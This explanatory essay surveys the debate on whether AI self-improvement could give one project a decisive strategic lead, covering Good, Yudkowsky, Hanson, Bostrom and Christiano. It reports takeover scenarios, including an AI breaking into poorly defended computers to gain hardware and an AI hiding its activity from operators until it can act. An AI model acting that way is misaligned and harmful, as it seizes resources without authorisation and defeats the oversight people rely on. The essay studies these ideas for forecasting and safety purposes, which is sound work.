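# Must AI self-improvement be local or fast to give one project a decisive lead?

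## What the question asks

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do better research. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term to everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and includes both gains that accelerate and gains that quickly fizzle out. In this broad sense, the process has already begun in a small way. Ord's examples include AI systems that found better methods for training neural networks, designed a more efficient algorithm for multiplying matrices and helped write the code for new AI systems.

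A further question is whether AI self-improvement would give one project (a company or government programme that builds advanced AI) a lead that no rival or coalition could overcome. Some people expect the first project whose systems substantially improve themselves to pull away from everyone else. Others expect each advance to spread, so that nobody stays far ahead for long. Both camps include people who think AI will greatly speed up AI research. They disagree mainly about who will end up with the gains and who can respond in time.

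### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the classic version of the idea in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. There would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. He added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

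He had described the steps more concretely three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, schooling it, explaining to it how its parts fit together, and setting it to work on a successor that would be bigger and much more economical. After that, he expected medicine and other pressing fields to make giant strides every month. He thought the machine would be expensive but "cheap at the price". He also didn't assume that a single project would win. If the first two machines were in America and Russia, he wrote, they would presumably decide to connect themselves into one, and he wanted the United Nations to control the combined machine.

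Good's word "unquestionably" is contested because a machine that can design a better machine may find each further improvement harder than the last, in which case the sequence peters out. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) therefore restated the issue as one of returns, meaning how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve intelligence. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, though he disclaimed any argument by analogy. Each neutron in a reactor produces k new ones on average, so the reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. When Enrico Fermi's team started the Chicago reactor in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons that fission releases immediately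 had reached the same k by themselves, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

So a process can be self-reinforcing without being fast. Its speed depends a lot on how long each cycle takes. For AI research, Ord calls this the generation time, meaning the time from an improvement to its use in making the next one. This could take months if developers must train and test a whole new system before it can contribute, but they might be able to use a better piece of research software the same day.

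### Takeoff, decisive strategic advantage and singleton

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. If AI systems matched a competent human researcher one January and, by the next, could find in a week what the whole field would otherwise have needed a decade to find, takeoff would have lasted a year. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began a long debate about takeoff in 2008, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected that weeks or hours would bring "a fast, local increase in capability", a phrase that *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes from the book. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, which the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes as having no single moment when industrialization happened.

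Decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarized the chapter of his book *Superintelligence* that introduces the term, and her readers discussed whether it applied to the United States in 1945. One suggested that the United States, with the only atomic bombs and the means to make more, could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities at once. Another doubted this, arguing that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that a few more ruined cities would not have crippled it. Grace found the suggestion plausible but noted that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group inside it would have had a much harder time.

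The United States did not make the attempt, but under the definition an actor can have a decisive strategic advantage without using it. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, writes in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the faction that could take over the world might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck.

If a project did gain a decisive lead, the result might be a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify. A decisive technological lead is one way to form a singleton, and Bostrom describes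 others, including the gradual convergence of all advanced societies on the same values. Good's two machines, linked by agreement, would have formed a singleton without either beating the other.

### Local, fast, instantaneous, costless

The popular picture of an AI that rewrites itself overnight and takes over the world by morning combines four claims that can be true or false separately: that the improvement is local, that it is fast relative to rivals, that it is instantaneous, and that it requires no resources.

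Improvement is local when its gains stay mostly inside the project that made them, and distributed when it draws on many projects and spreads to them. This spread is called diffusion, and it can happen through publication, sale, copying, staff moves or theft. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference by asking why the leading economy has not left the runner-up far behind, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. His answer is that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China was growing by about 8% a year and Australia by about 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Human ancestors, by contrast, moved further and further ahead of chimpanzees because the genetic changes that improved their brains never entered the chimpanzee gene pool.

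Speed relative to rivals compares the pace of improvement with the time others need to copy it or respond to it, so no particular number of days makes a takeoff fast in this sense. Grace reports that in the historical cases Bostrom examined, the leading project was between a few months and a few years ahead of the next. If a rival is six months behind, a three-month takeoff ends before the rival's begins. A five-year takeoff leaves the rival most of that time to follow the same path and learn from the leader's results.

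"Instantaneous" and "costless" describe self-improvement itself, without comparing it to a rival's progress. Hardly anyone who has thought seriously about the process believes it would be either. Even Yudkowsky's timescale of weeks or hours is not instantaneous. In some mathematical models of self-improvement, capability rises to infinity at a finite date, but Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes this will actually happen, and he shows that such growth would require the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

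As for cost, the models that Ord reviews calculate AI research labour as computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so without computing power there is no labour, however good the software. Even what researchers call a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone drives accelerating AI progress, requires money for electricity and for the chips already in use.

A lead, on the other hand, exists only between one project and another, and slow progress can produce one. Human evolution took millions of years and still left chimpanzees behind. Similarly, a company might spend four years and $300 billion on automated research, keep its methods to itself, and finish eight months ahead of its nearest rival. If those last eight months brought more progress than everything before them, the rival would face a very large gap. Another company's AI might find, in one afternoon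 and at almost no cost, a change that doubles its research ability. If the company published the change that evening and its competitors installed it the next morning, nobody would gain a lead from it.

The common objection that self-improvement would take time or money therefore doesn't refute the claim that one project could gain a decisive lead, since defenders of that claim can accept the four years and the $300 billion. Evidence of rapid progress doesn't establish the claim either, because the same advances might reach all the leading projects within weeks, and then none would pull away from the others.

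Duration and cost still matter as evidence. A longer process gives rivals more time to copy the leader and governments more time to notice. The effect of cost is harder to judge. High cost probably reduces the number of projects that can follow the leader, but a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars may have to raise the money by selling its systems, which would spread them to others.

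### What a decisive lead requires

A project's lead can be measured in time or in capability. The lead in time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The gap in capability is how much better the leader's systems are than the follower's at the same moment. A follower six months behind faces a small gap in capability if there is little progress in that time, but an enormous one if there is as much progress as used to take decades.

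For a lead to become decisive, three conditions must hold:

- the gap in capability grows;
- it grows before rivals copy the advances or react to them;
- the leader can turn it into power.

A lead has to grow to become decisive, because leads of a few months or years are common in technology and do not normally put anyone within reach of world domination. Recursive self-improvement might change that. Ord writes that it would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely by widening the gap between a leading AI system and a rival only a few months behind. How much the gap widens depends on the law by which capability grows.

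Timing matters because rivals will respond to the leader, and they can do more than match its technology. Grace's summary lists diffusion of ideas, regulation and the expropriation of the leader's winnings among the factors that set the size of the gap. Rivals could also pool their efforts, or a hostile state could sabotage the data centres the leader depends on. These responses can be effective without closing the gap, as long as they come before it is too wide for them to work.

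A leading project must still turn the gap into power, and Grace gives a good reason not to assume that it will. All the copies of an AI system together might be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still give nobody a decisive strategic advantage, because different parties across society control different copies. She regards this as the usual outcome for new technologies. The importance of a gap also depends on what the leader can do with it. Between rivals, a modest edge in a weapon that nobody can defend against could matter more than a huge edge in proving theorems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions can control does not by itself show that control is inadequate, and that a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe.

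### Three views

Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of the view that one project will gain a decisive lead, and Bostrom wrote the most influential book-length account of it. On this view, a project's AI can improve itself faster than outsiders can copy it or respond. Yudkowsky calls the purest version of this scenario an extremely local takeoff.

Hanson and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expect improvement to be spread across many projects. In a guest contribution to Grace's post, Christiano argues that a small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its technological advantage outweighs its small size.

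A third view holds that slow progress can still give a decisive lead. Kaj Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a fairly small edge in one crucial field, such as biological warfare, might be enough. Kokotajlo (2019) reached a similar conclusion from historical cases in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, but he later found a serious mistake in his argument.

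## The view that one project will pull away

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky predicted a fast, local takeoff, which he nicknamed FOOM. He expected one AI to become far more intelligent than anything else within weeks or hours, and to quickly produce technology that would take people decades. This would probably include molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. The AI might start by ordering custom proteins online from laboratories that deliver in 72 hours. He wrote that most people who rejected the scenario objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". Yudkowsky argued for the two separately.

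### Why the improvement would be fast

Yudkowsky's main argument is that an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own design. People used their brains to invent farming, science and computers, but they could not use those inventions to redesign their brains. An AI that finds a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories can install it in itself and tackle the next problem with a better memory.

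Yudkowsky compared this to a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, so the total grows in a straight line, y = mt. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest earns more each year. The growth rate then depends on the amount already accumulated, dy/dt = my, so the total grows exponentially, y = e^(mt). On a $100 bond paying 10% a year, thirty years of interest come to $300 if spent and about $1,645 if reinvested. Human technology had grown roughly exponentially while human brains stayed the same, so Yudkowsky expected steeper growth once research also improved the researcher.

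Self-improvement can also stall. A compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) might rewrite itself to run 50% faster and then have no further improvements to make. Eurisko, a program that could revise its own rules of thumb, made a few useful revisions and then stopped improving. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement would either stall like this or accelerate explosively, because a gradual takeoff would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

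Mathematically, self-improvement can also follow a path between a stall and an explosion. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of current ability, for example, ability eventually grows with the square of time. Any power of ability below one also gives steady growth of this kind. Yudkowsky's argument about pace is stronger. Human research runs at the speed of human brains, and an AI that rewrites its own code need not keep to that speed. But this doesn't show that the process would take weeks, and he doubted that anyone could solve such equations to predict a real takeoff.

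He therefore looked to human evolution for evidence about returns. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*, and human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains. He inferred that better brains had not become drastically harder to find, at least up to the human level. Hanson replied that the fourfold difference was far from enough to show this. Even if Yudkowsky is right about evolution, the inference to AI is weak, since engineers might already have used up the easy improvements that evolution was still finding.

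He also expected fast improvement because an AI could quickly gain more hardware. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out its planned improvements. It might then rent far more computers, or break into badly defended ones. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five, and each improvement along the way would shorten the time further. He noted that hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

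Yudkowsky expected the steepest part of the rise to begin once an AI could do AI research as human experts do. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he argued that this threshold could be no higher than an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, running very fast and with many lines of thought in parallel, because if that AI couldn't design a better one, neither could people. His median guess was that a takeoff could start well below this level, though it would need much more than a self-improving compiler.

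### Why the gains would stay in one place

Fast self-improvement would not put one project far ahead if all the others could use its improvements. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that they mostly couldn't, because AI systems differed too much inside. Even two copies of the same program, shown the same apple, might each form a concept of it that the other could not read. Programs with different designs would have even less in common. He pointed out that developers could download a database of chess games but could not buy an understanding of chess and plug it into their own program. He thought improvements to an AI's code would be as hard to transfer as its knowledge.

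General insights are easier to pass on, and he accepted that some would be well worth selling. But an AI able to understand another system's insight and build it into its own code would already be good enough to do AI research. He thought the takeoff should have started by then, so easy exchange of insights would come too late to stop one project from pulling ahead.

Five years later, Yudkowsky devoted a section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to locality. His contrast between China and the chimpanzees comes from that section and depends on whether improvements can spread. Hominids may well have had a feedback loop in which better brains increased the selection pressure for even better brains. But he argued that this loop would not have carried them far ahead if their genes had kept crossing into other primates.

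He then described two extremes for AI:

| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange between AIs | Designs are so different that AIs can share little knowledge or code | Designs are similar, and AIs trade knowledge and code freely |
| New discoveries | Leading projects keep most of their research secret | Selling a discovery to many AIs pays better than hiding it |
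| Number of projects | A few leaders | A great many |
| Main source of improvement | The first AI to take off has a basic algorithm that nobody else has, and improves itself | Each AI improves mostly through the world economy and published research |
| Effect of more hardware | The AI remains one system with coherent goals | Large AIs split into parts with separate goals |
| Small leads | A late spike in ability makes them enormous | They stay small because followers catch up cheaply |
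| Result | A singleton | Much trade and no global coordination |

He suggested that in the local case, projects might keep quiet for commercial reasons, as hedge funds do, or out of concern about the consequences, as the physicist Leo Szilard did when he delayed telling the world about nuclear chain reactions. The row on small leads is the most important. If the nearest competitor is only seven days behind, but in the last seven days the leader has become superintelligent or worked out how to build nanotechnology, the leader can now shut the competitor down or restrict its growth.

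The features in each column don't have to go together, and Yudkowsky stressed that one factor could outweigh the others. If the returns on self-improvement were high enough, one project would win no matter how many competitors it had or how similar their designs were. He imagined a trick that gives its discoverer superintelligence and nanotechnology five seconds later. A rival would be very unlikely to find the same trick in that time, and the discoverer would have no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars, because keeping it secret for five seconds would bring so much more.

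Yudkowsky introduced this as a case so extreme that even he didn't find it plausible. It shows that secrecy and incompatible designs matter less as takeoff gets faster, because other projects have less time to learn anything. The one exception he allowed was that a sufficiently large mind might inevitably break up into quarrelling parts.

He leaned towards the local outcome, mostly because he expected very high returns. He now gave less weight to the incompatibility of AI designs, on which much of the argument had rested in 2008. He acknowledged that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms. This, together with Hanson's argument that designs would converge, moved him "significantly" towards regarding a takeoff among many AIs as "not completely unthinkable". He also thought the two outcomes might be close enough for policy to decide between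 them, for instance if a well-intentioned project received enough money, computing power and talent to get clearly ahead.

### Bostrom's version

Bostrom made a more cautious case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He says takeoff begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult's general intelligence and ends when it far exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity. He calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes, hours or days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the same categories. He treats the speed of takeoff separately from the share of the world economy that takes part in it.

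He divides takeoffs by duration because duration determines what outsiders can do. Over decades, governments could negotiate treaties, train experts and replace policies that failed. In a moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, they could use existing institutions but would struggle to build new ones. A project might keep a moderate takeoff secret, although an intelligence agency watching for one could have the project nationalized or closed. In a fast takeoff, almost everything would depend on preparations made beforehand.

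Bostrom conceded that a fast or moderate takeoff has no historical precedent. The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and the Agricultural Revolution took longer. He still thought that a slow takeoff was unlikely, and explained why with a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Progress speeds up if optimization power grows, recalcitrance falls, or both. The formula helped Bostrom separate two reasons for expecting a fast rise, but it doesn't predict a particular speed, because nobody has settled how to measure either quantity.

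One reason AI might improve quickly is that its resistance to improvement might fall near the human level. If a single missing insight had held AI back, finding it might take a system from well below human ability to well above it. Or a system might contain a general reasoning component that improves for years without visible effect, because the specialized components still give better answers. Once it overtakes them, the whole system starts to improve as quickly as that component does. The other reason is that the effort put into improving the system might grow. After the point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system's own work is the main source of its improvement, so each gain adds to the effort behind the next one.

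The crossover also bears on locality. In the discussion of Bostrom's next chapter, Grace pointed out that before the crossover, most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A project would therefore have little chance of pulling away through self-improvement until it passed the crossover. Its position relative to rivals at that point would matter more than how long it had been ahead.

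In the book's next chapter, Bostrom considered whether the frontrunner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, drawing on the gaps between leaders and followers in past technology races. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. The United States launched its first satellite less than four months after Sputnik. If AI projects were similarly far apart, a takeoff lasting days would almost certainly be over before the second project began its own. During a takeoff lasting decades, several projects would probably be under way at once, none overwhelmingly ahead. Bostrom thought a moderate takeoff could have either outcome. One lasting a year would favour the leader if the gap were as long as in the atomic race, but not if it were as short as in the satellite race.

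The comparison assumes that followers would reach the starting point about as late as they did in earlier races, and that the leader's success would not help them get there sooner. It also gives little indication of how likely each speed is. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, reported in his review of the book that Bostrom held a slow takeoff "cannot be excluded". The claim that a fast takeoff could lead to dominance is less controversial. Christiano, who doubts that one project will pull away, agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could give a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise, but he saw little reason to expect such an advantage otherwise.

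### What the view takes for granted

Yudkowsky's story requires an AI to turn a short research lead into physical power. If a laboratory needs 72 hours to deliver proteins, a seven-day lead allows only two rounds of orders. The AI would have to get its designs almost right without experiments, or gain power without a laboratory. He thought a superintelligence could do this, but that doesn't follow from fast self-improvement.

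He also expected clever algorithms to matter much more than large amounts of hardware. In the 2008 debate he guessed that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as capable as a human one. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which compares both men's predictions with later events, counts this heavily against him. The modern era of AI is usually dated from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program whose developers used graphics chips to make it far larger than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computing power behind the largest projects doubled about every six months. This growth weakens his argument about hardware in particular, because an AI that already occupies a large share of the world's best chips cannot multiply its computing power thousands of times by renting more, as one that starts on a small cluster can.

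Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that capabilities scaled a great deal without self-improvement, which he had not expected, and that AI might therefore remain for a while at an interesting level, short of superintelligence, before any intelligence explosion. In *Follow-ups to the Ngo/Yudkowsky conversation*, he told the programmer Jaan Tallinn that AI had advanced "much faster and earlier" in the 2010s than he had argued to Hanson. He now separates the claim that ability can rise quickly when developers enlarge a system or train it for longer from the claim that a sufficiently capable AI can improve itself all the way to superintelligence. Rapid progress from larger systems and longer training doesn't confirm the claim about self-improvement.

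Nor does it refute his claim. In 2008 he said that smooth progress to average human ability, driven by programmers, would count against him to some degree. But he ruled out such a system continuing to improve smoothly beyond the smartest humans without ever understanding its own workings or undergoing an intelligence explosion. Testing this claim requires evidence from systems that can do AI research as well as the best people, so earlier progress can't settle it.

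The view also depends on how much a single project can discover on its own. Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights, or perhaps only one or two important ones, separated the AI of his day from human level, so a small team might find them alone. He later cited AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself to play Go better than any human without studying human games, as evidence that a good design can succeed without centuries of accumulated knowledge. Hanson thought this was very weak evidence because Go is a narrow task. Language models, which are far more general, learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

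Those models have also made AI systems much more alike. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that most of the field has converged on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer, so an improvement made for one purpose often works for others. Some commenters on the post thought Yudkowsky had been closer to the truth, since developers still train most models afresh and two language models cannot directly exchange what they have learned. Both sides have a point, but about different kinds of transfer. An AI may be unable to read another AI's concepts even though its engineers can easily adopt a rival's training method. To pull away, a project must also keep rivals from adopting its methods, or move so fast that they have no time to use them.

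## The view that improvement will be spread across many projects

Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would make the world economy grow much faster. In their debate, he wrote that past trends pointed to a transition some time in the next century. It would last several years and leave the economy growing a hundred to a thousand times faster than before. Even at the low end of that range, an economy that had doubled every fifteen years would double in less than two months. But he could not see how one project would achieve such growth without the others, and near the end of the debate he called locality the "real sticking point".

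Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's argument as ending with the claim that a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins, however far behind it starts. That gives a single winner only if just one project has the faster growth rate. Hanson expected the whole AI industry to share it, with each developer's improvements helping the others make further improvements.

### Thousands of small insights

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to enter the wider market only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work.

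The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, the computer scientist whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that tried to do so for years. The team never came close to displacing anyone. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a demonstration of modern software would have saved the team. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

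Yudkowsky blamed Engelbart's failure on weak feedback, because better tools did not give the engineers better brains. This is a good reason not to treat Engelbart as a close precedent, but it doesn't address Hanson's point about where small insights come from. A project working alone would need a substitute for the outside community, perhaps an enormous number of experiments run by its own systems.

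Hanson framed the issue as architecture versus content. He used "architecture" to mean a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean the many small modules that fill it, including knowledge of what to pay attention to. If AI improves mostly by gaining content, developers who follow common standards can build on each other's work, and someone who starts from scratch will rarely beat them. The whole industry might then grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. He later compared people who imagine a single project inventing superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and pictures a blacksmith forging it in his workshop.

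A project could still pull far ahead if it found a long run of powerful architectural insights. Hanson imagined twenty of them, each doubling the system's effectiveness and helping the project find the next. Together they would make the system about a million times as effective, which he thought was nowhere near enough. He measured ability by total capacity to get things done, and assumed the world's capacity was roughly that of ten billion people. A system that starts at the level of one person would therefore need about 33 doublings to match the world, and one that starts lower would need more.

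This target is probably too high. A project could overpower the world without outproducing it if it is far enough ahead in the right field. It can also gain capacity by running more copies of its system, which takes computing power but no new insight. Still, the calculation shows how much a small project with little hardware would have to discover by itself.

In a passage of his 2016 book *The Age of Em* quoted by Luke Muehlhauser, Hanson added that high-level architecture had made only a modest difference in sixty years of AI research. He also offered a different explanation for the gap between humans and other primates, a gap that Yudkowsky relies on heavily in his argument. Hanson argued that humans seem to have won mainly by sharing culture, and that a small difference in brains may have been enough to cross the threshold at which culture starts to accumulate. On this account, humans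 took off collectively, but chimpanzees gained nothing because they were outside the group that shared. A company whose many AI systems learn only from one another might leave outsiders behind in the same way.

### Leaks, standards and past transitions

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the leader in any industry gets ahead of its competitors. Leaks narrow the gap by letting competitors copy the leader, and shared standards narrow it by helping them understand what they copy. Mutual dependence also narrows it, since a winner that buys parts from other firms passes on some of its gains. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if past wins make future wins easier. Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list but wanted to add how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of work. Hanson wasn't sure what this added, and saw no reason to think that past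 success would help AIs more than it helps human teams with good tools.

Hanson thought history supported this view. Today's form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less unequal results. He thought the main reason was that information had come to leak much more easily, partly because people shared more standards. He expected this to continue with AI, and suggested that developers who feared losing could also exchange shares in one another's projects.

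Farming and industry are weaker precedents than they look, because knowledge of their methods was spread across whole economies and could leak from many places. A factory owner had to hire workers who might leave and buy machines from makers who also supplied competitors. If a company's AI systems do most of its research, far fewer people need to know how the newest methods work. The company still depends on outsiders for chips, electricity and money, but a chip supplier doesn't have to know what its customer has discovered.

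*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to extrapolating from economic history unless an analysis of how AI works already gives a roughly similar answer. Nobody would use growth trends to predict the economic effects of a 100-megaton bomb, because anyone who knows what the bomb does can see that the trends are irrelevant. The objection is strongest against Hanson's estimate of future growth rates. It is weaker against his list of factors, because they explain how a lead would grow or shrink, and each can be checked for AI.

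Hanson also thought outsiders might have time to intervene. Yudkowsky had written that his argument would survive a takeoff lasting two years, and Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk because people would understand the problem better later.

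### Christiano: slightly weaker AI comes first

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that AI progress will accelerate continuously and be spread much more widely than a breakthrough within a small group. He reasoned that someone will build very powerful AI before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, because a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build. He expected the less powerful AI to already transform the world and speed up research.

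Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even the slow takeoff in this debate would be very fast. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

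He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Developers will use it, so research will already be moving faster when the better AI arrives. He also expects AI's contributions to resemble ordinary research, which companies can share much as they do today.

Spreading improvement across many projects limits a frontrunner because its rivals also have AI to speed up their research. If the leading company's new system can do in a week what used to take human researchers a year, the company could soon be decades ahead of rivals that have only human researchers. But if the rivals have slightly older systems that need nine days for the same work, they can find many of the same results soon afterwards, and use their own AI to detect attacks and defend against them. Fast research alone doesn't remove this protection, because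 the rivals are also advancing quickly.

Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of notes on a personal wiki, uses a thought experiment to show why rivals matter. If a self-improving AI suddenly appeared in a world without other capable AI, even Christiano would probably expect it to win outright. The page suggests he thinks that, in the realistic case, the runners-up could fight back fairly effectively and would soon reach the leader's current level, although the leader would have advanced further by then.

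Weaker systems may also be dangerous before anyone builds stronger ones. Issawiki quotes the technologist Eric Drexler, who finds it extremely implausible that humanity will face high-level AI before it has AI that an ingenious, well-resourced group could use decisively. This supports Christiano's claim that the world will change early, but it also means somebody might gain a decisive advantage during the gradual period.

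### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage before he and Christiano argued about it in 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI would have precursors but denied that those precursors must have had much effect. He argued that an AI built with nineteen of the twenty necessary insights might have far less than 95% of the final system's ability. He suggested that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also said that AlphaGo, the 2016 program that beat a Go champion, broke the trend in Go even though it added little to existing AI techniques.

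Yudkowsky also argued that a small gain in ability can cause a large change in behaviour. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to behave well and wait, while one that could hide everything might act. The world might therefore see little of the weaker system's power, even if the two were built only hours apart.

His favourite example was again the gap between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains are mostly alike in design but who have had vastly different effects on the world. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for a long time. AI companies look for useful abilities and will take any easy improvement they find. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the chimpanzees to a company that makes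 excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once it set one up, but few companies make that mistake.

Christiano's answer weakens the chimpanzee analogy, but it doesn't show that AI has no such thresholds, because developers can only find improvements they know how to look for. The AlphaGo example is harder to dismiss, because its developers were trying to build a strong Go program, as others had been for years. But Go had attracted far less investment than AI research does now, and Christiano's argument is strongest where many well-funded teams are already competing.

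The two also disagreed about economic growth. Yudkowsky expected output to stay close to its trend until a superintelligence ended the world, partly because regulators would keep weaker AI out of much of the economy. An AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but design was no longer what delayed vaccines.

However, economic growth is a poor test of whether one project will gain a decisive lead. If regulators kept self-driving cars off the roads for a decade while five companies had almost equally good research AI, output would grow slowly and no company would have a decisive lead. Or output might double in four years because one company sold its AI to the whole world and kept a much better system for itself.

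### Smooth progress and unequal projects

The world's best AI system can improve smoothly even if one project is far ahead of the others. Suppose it does so for five years, and one company builds every system that sets a new record. A graph of the best system would show no jumps, but the second company might be three years behind throughout.

Smooth progress up to a certain level also does not guarantee smooth progress beyond it. Issawiki describes a takeoff that is gradual until AI is slightly below human level in general intelligence, then very fast once AI crosses a threshold. Weaker AI would have transformed the world by then, as Christiano predicts, but the first project across the threshold could still pull far ahead of the others.

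Christiano's case needs a further premise, that several projects will work close to the frontier with similar methods and comparable resources. Competition lends this some support, since a company that sees a rival profit from an advance has good reason to invest in matching it. But the structure of the industry can change even while the technology improves smoothly. If costs rose until only one company could pay for the next generation of systems, the others might fall behind without any secret breakthrough.

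### Whose predictions have fared better

Both sides claim support from deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data and underlies most recent AI. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges Yudkowsky's and Hanson's predictions by how much events up to about the release of GPT-4 in 2023 would have surprised someone who held each view. It gives Hanson a slight advantage overall, mainly because AI designs have converged and computing power has been important.

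Yudkowsky was most clearly right about Cyc, a project to build AI by entering millions of linked facts by hand. Hanson admired Cyc and thought serious AI projects would import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought it understood nothing about the real world, and language models have since far surpassed it without using its database. Hanson also thought computer emulations of scanned human brains were slightly more likely to arrive first than AI written by programmers, but such emulations still seem a long way off.

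Hanson's post on Cyc complicates the credit he gets for emphasizing computing power. He had written that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, which describes deep learning well. But a commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that when Hanson called architecture overrated in the Cyc post, he was recommending large amounts of integrated, hand-coded knowledge. Developers have instead let fairly general programs learn from raw data. Hanson had described that approach as feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, and called it "pure fantasy".

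Yudkowsky later claimed that GPT-3, a 2020 language model with a simple design and a wide range of abilities, was even further toward his side of the debate than he had expected. The reviewer searched the debate for a clear prediction that simple designs would generalize so well and found none. Yudkowsky had predicted that human-level AI would work across many subjects, but such an AI could have a very complicated design.

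Hanson's claim about how progress happens has better support. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to a hundred little things instead of a few big ones. But Hanson's argument also requires the small improvements to come from many places, and their number doesn't establish that. One company can make a hundred small improvements and keep them all, and OpenAI published very little about how it built GPT-4.

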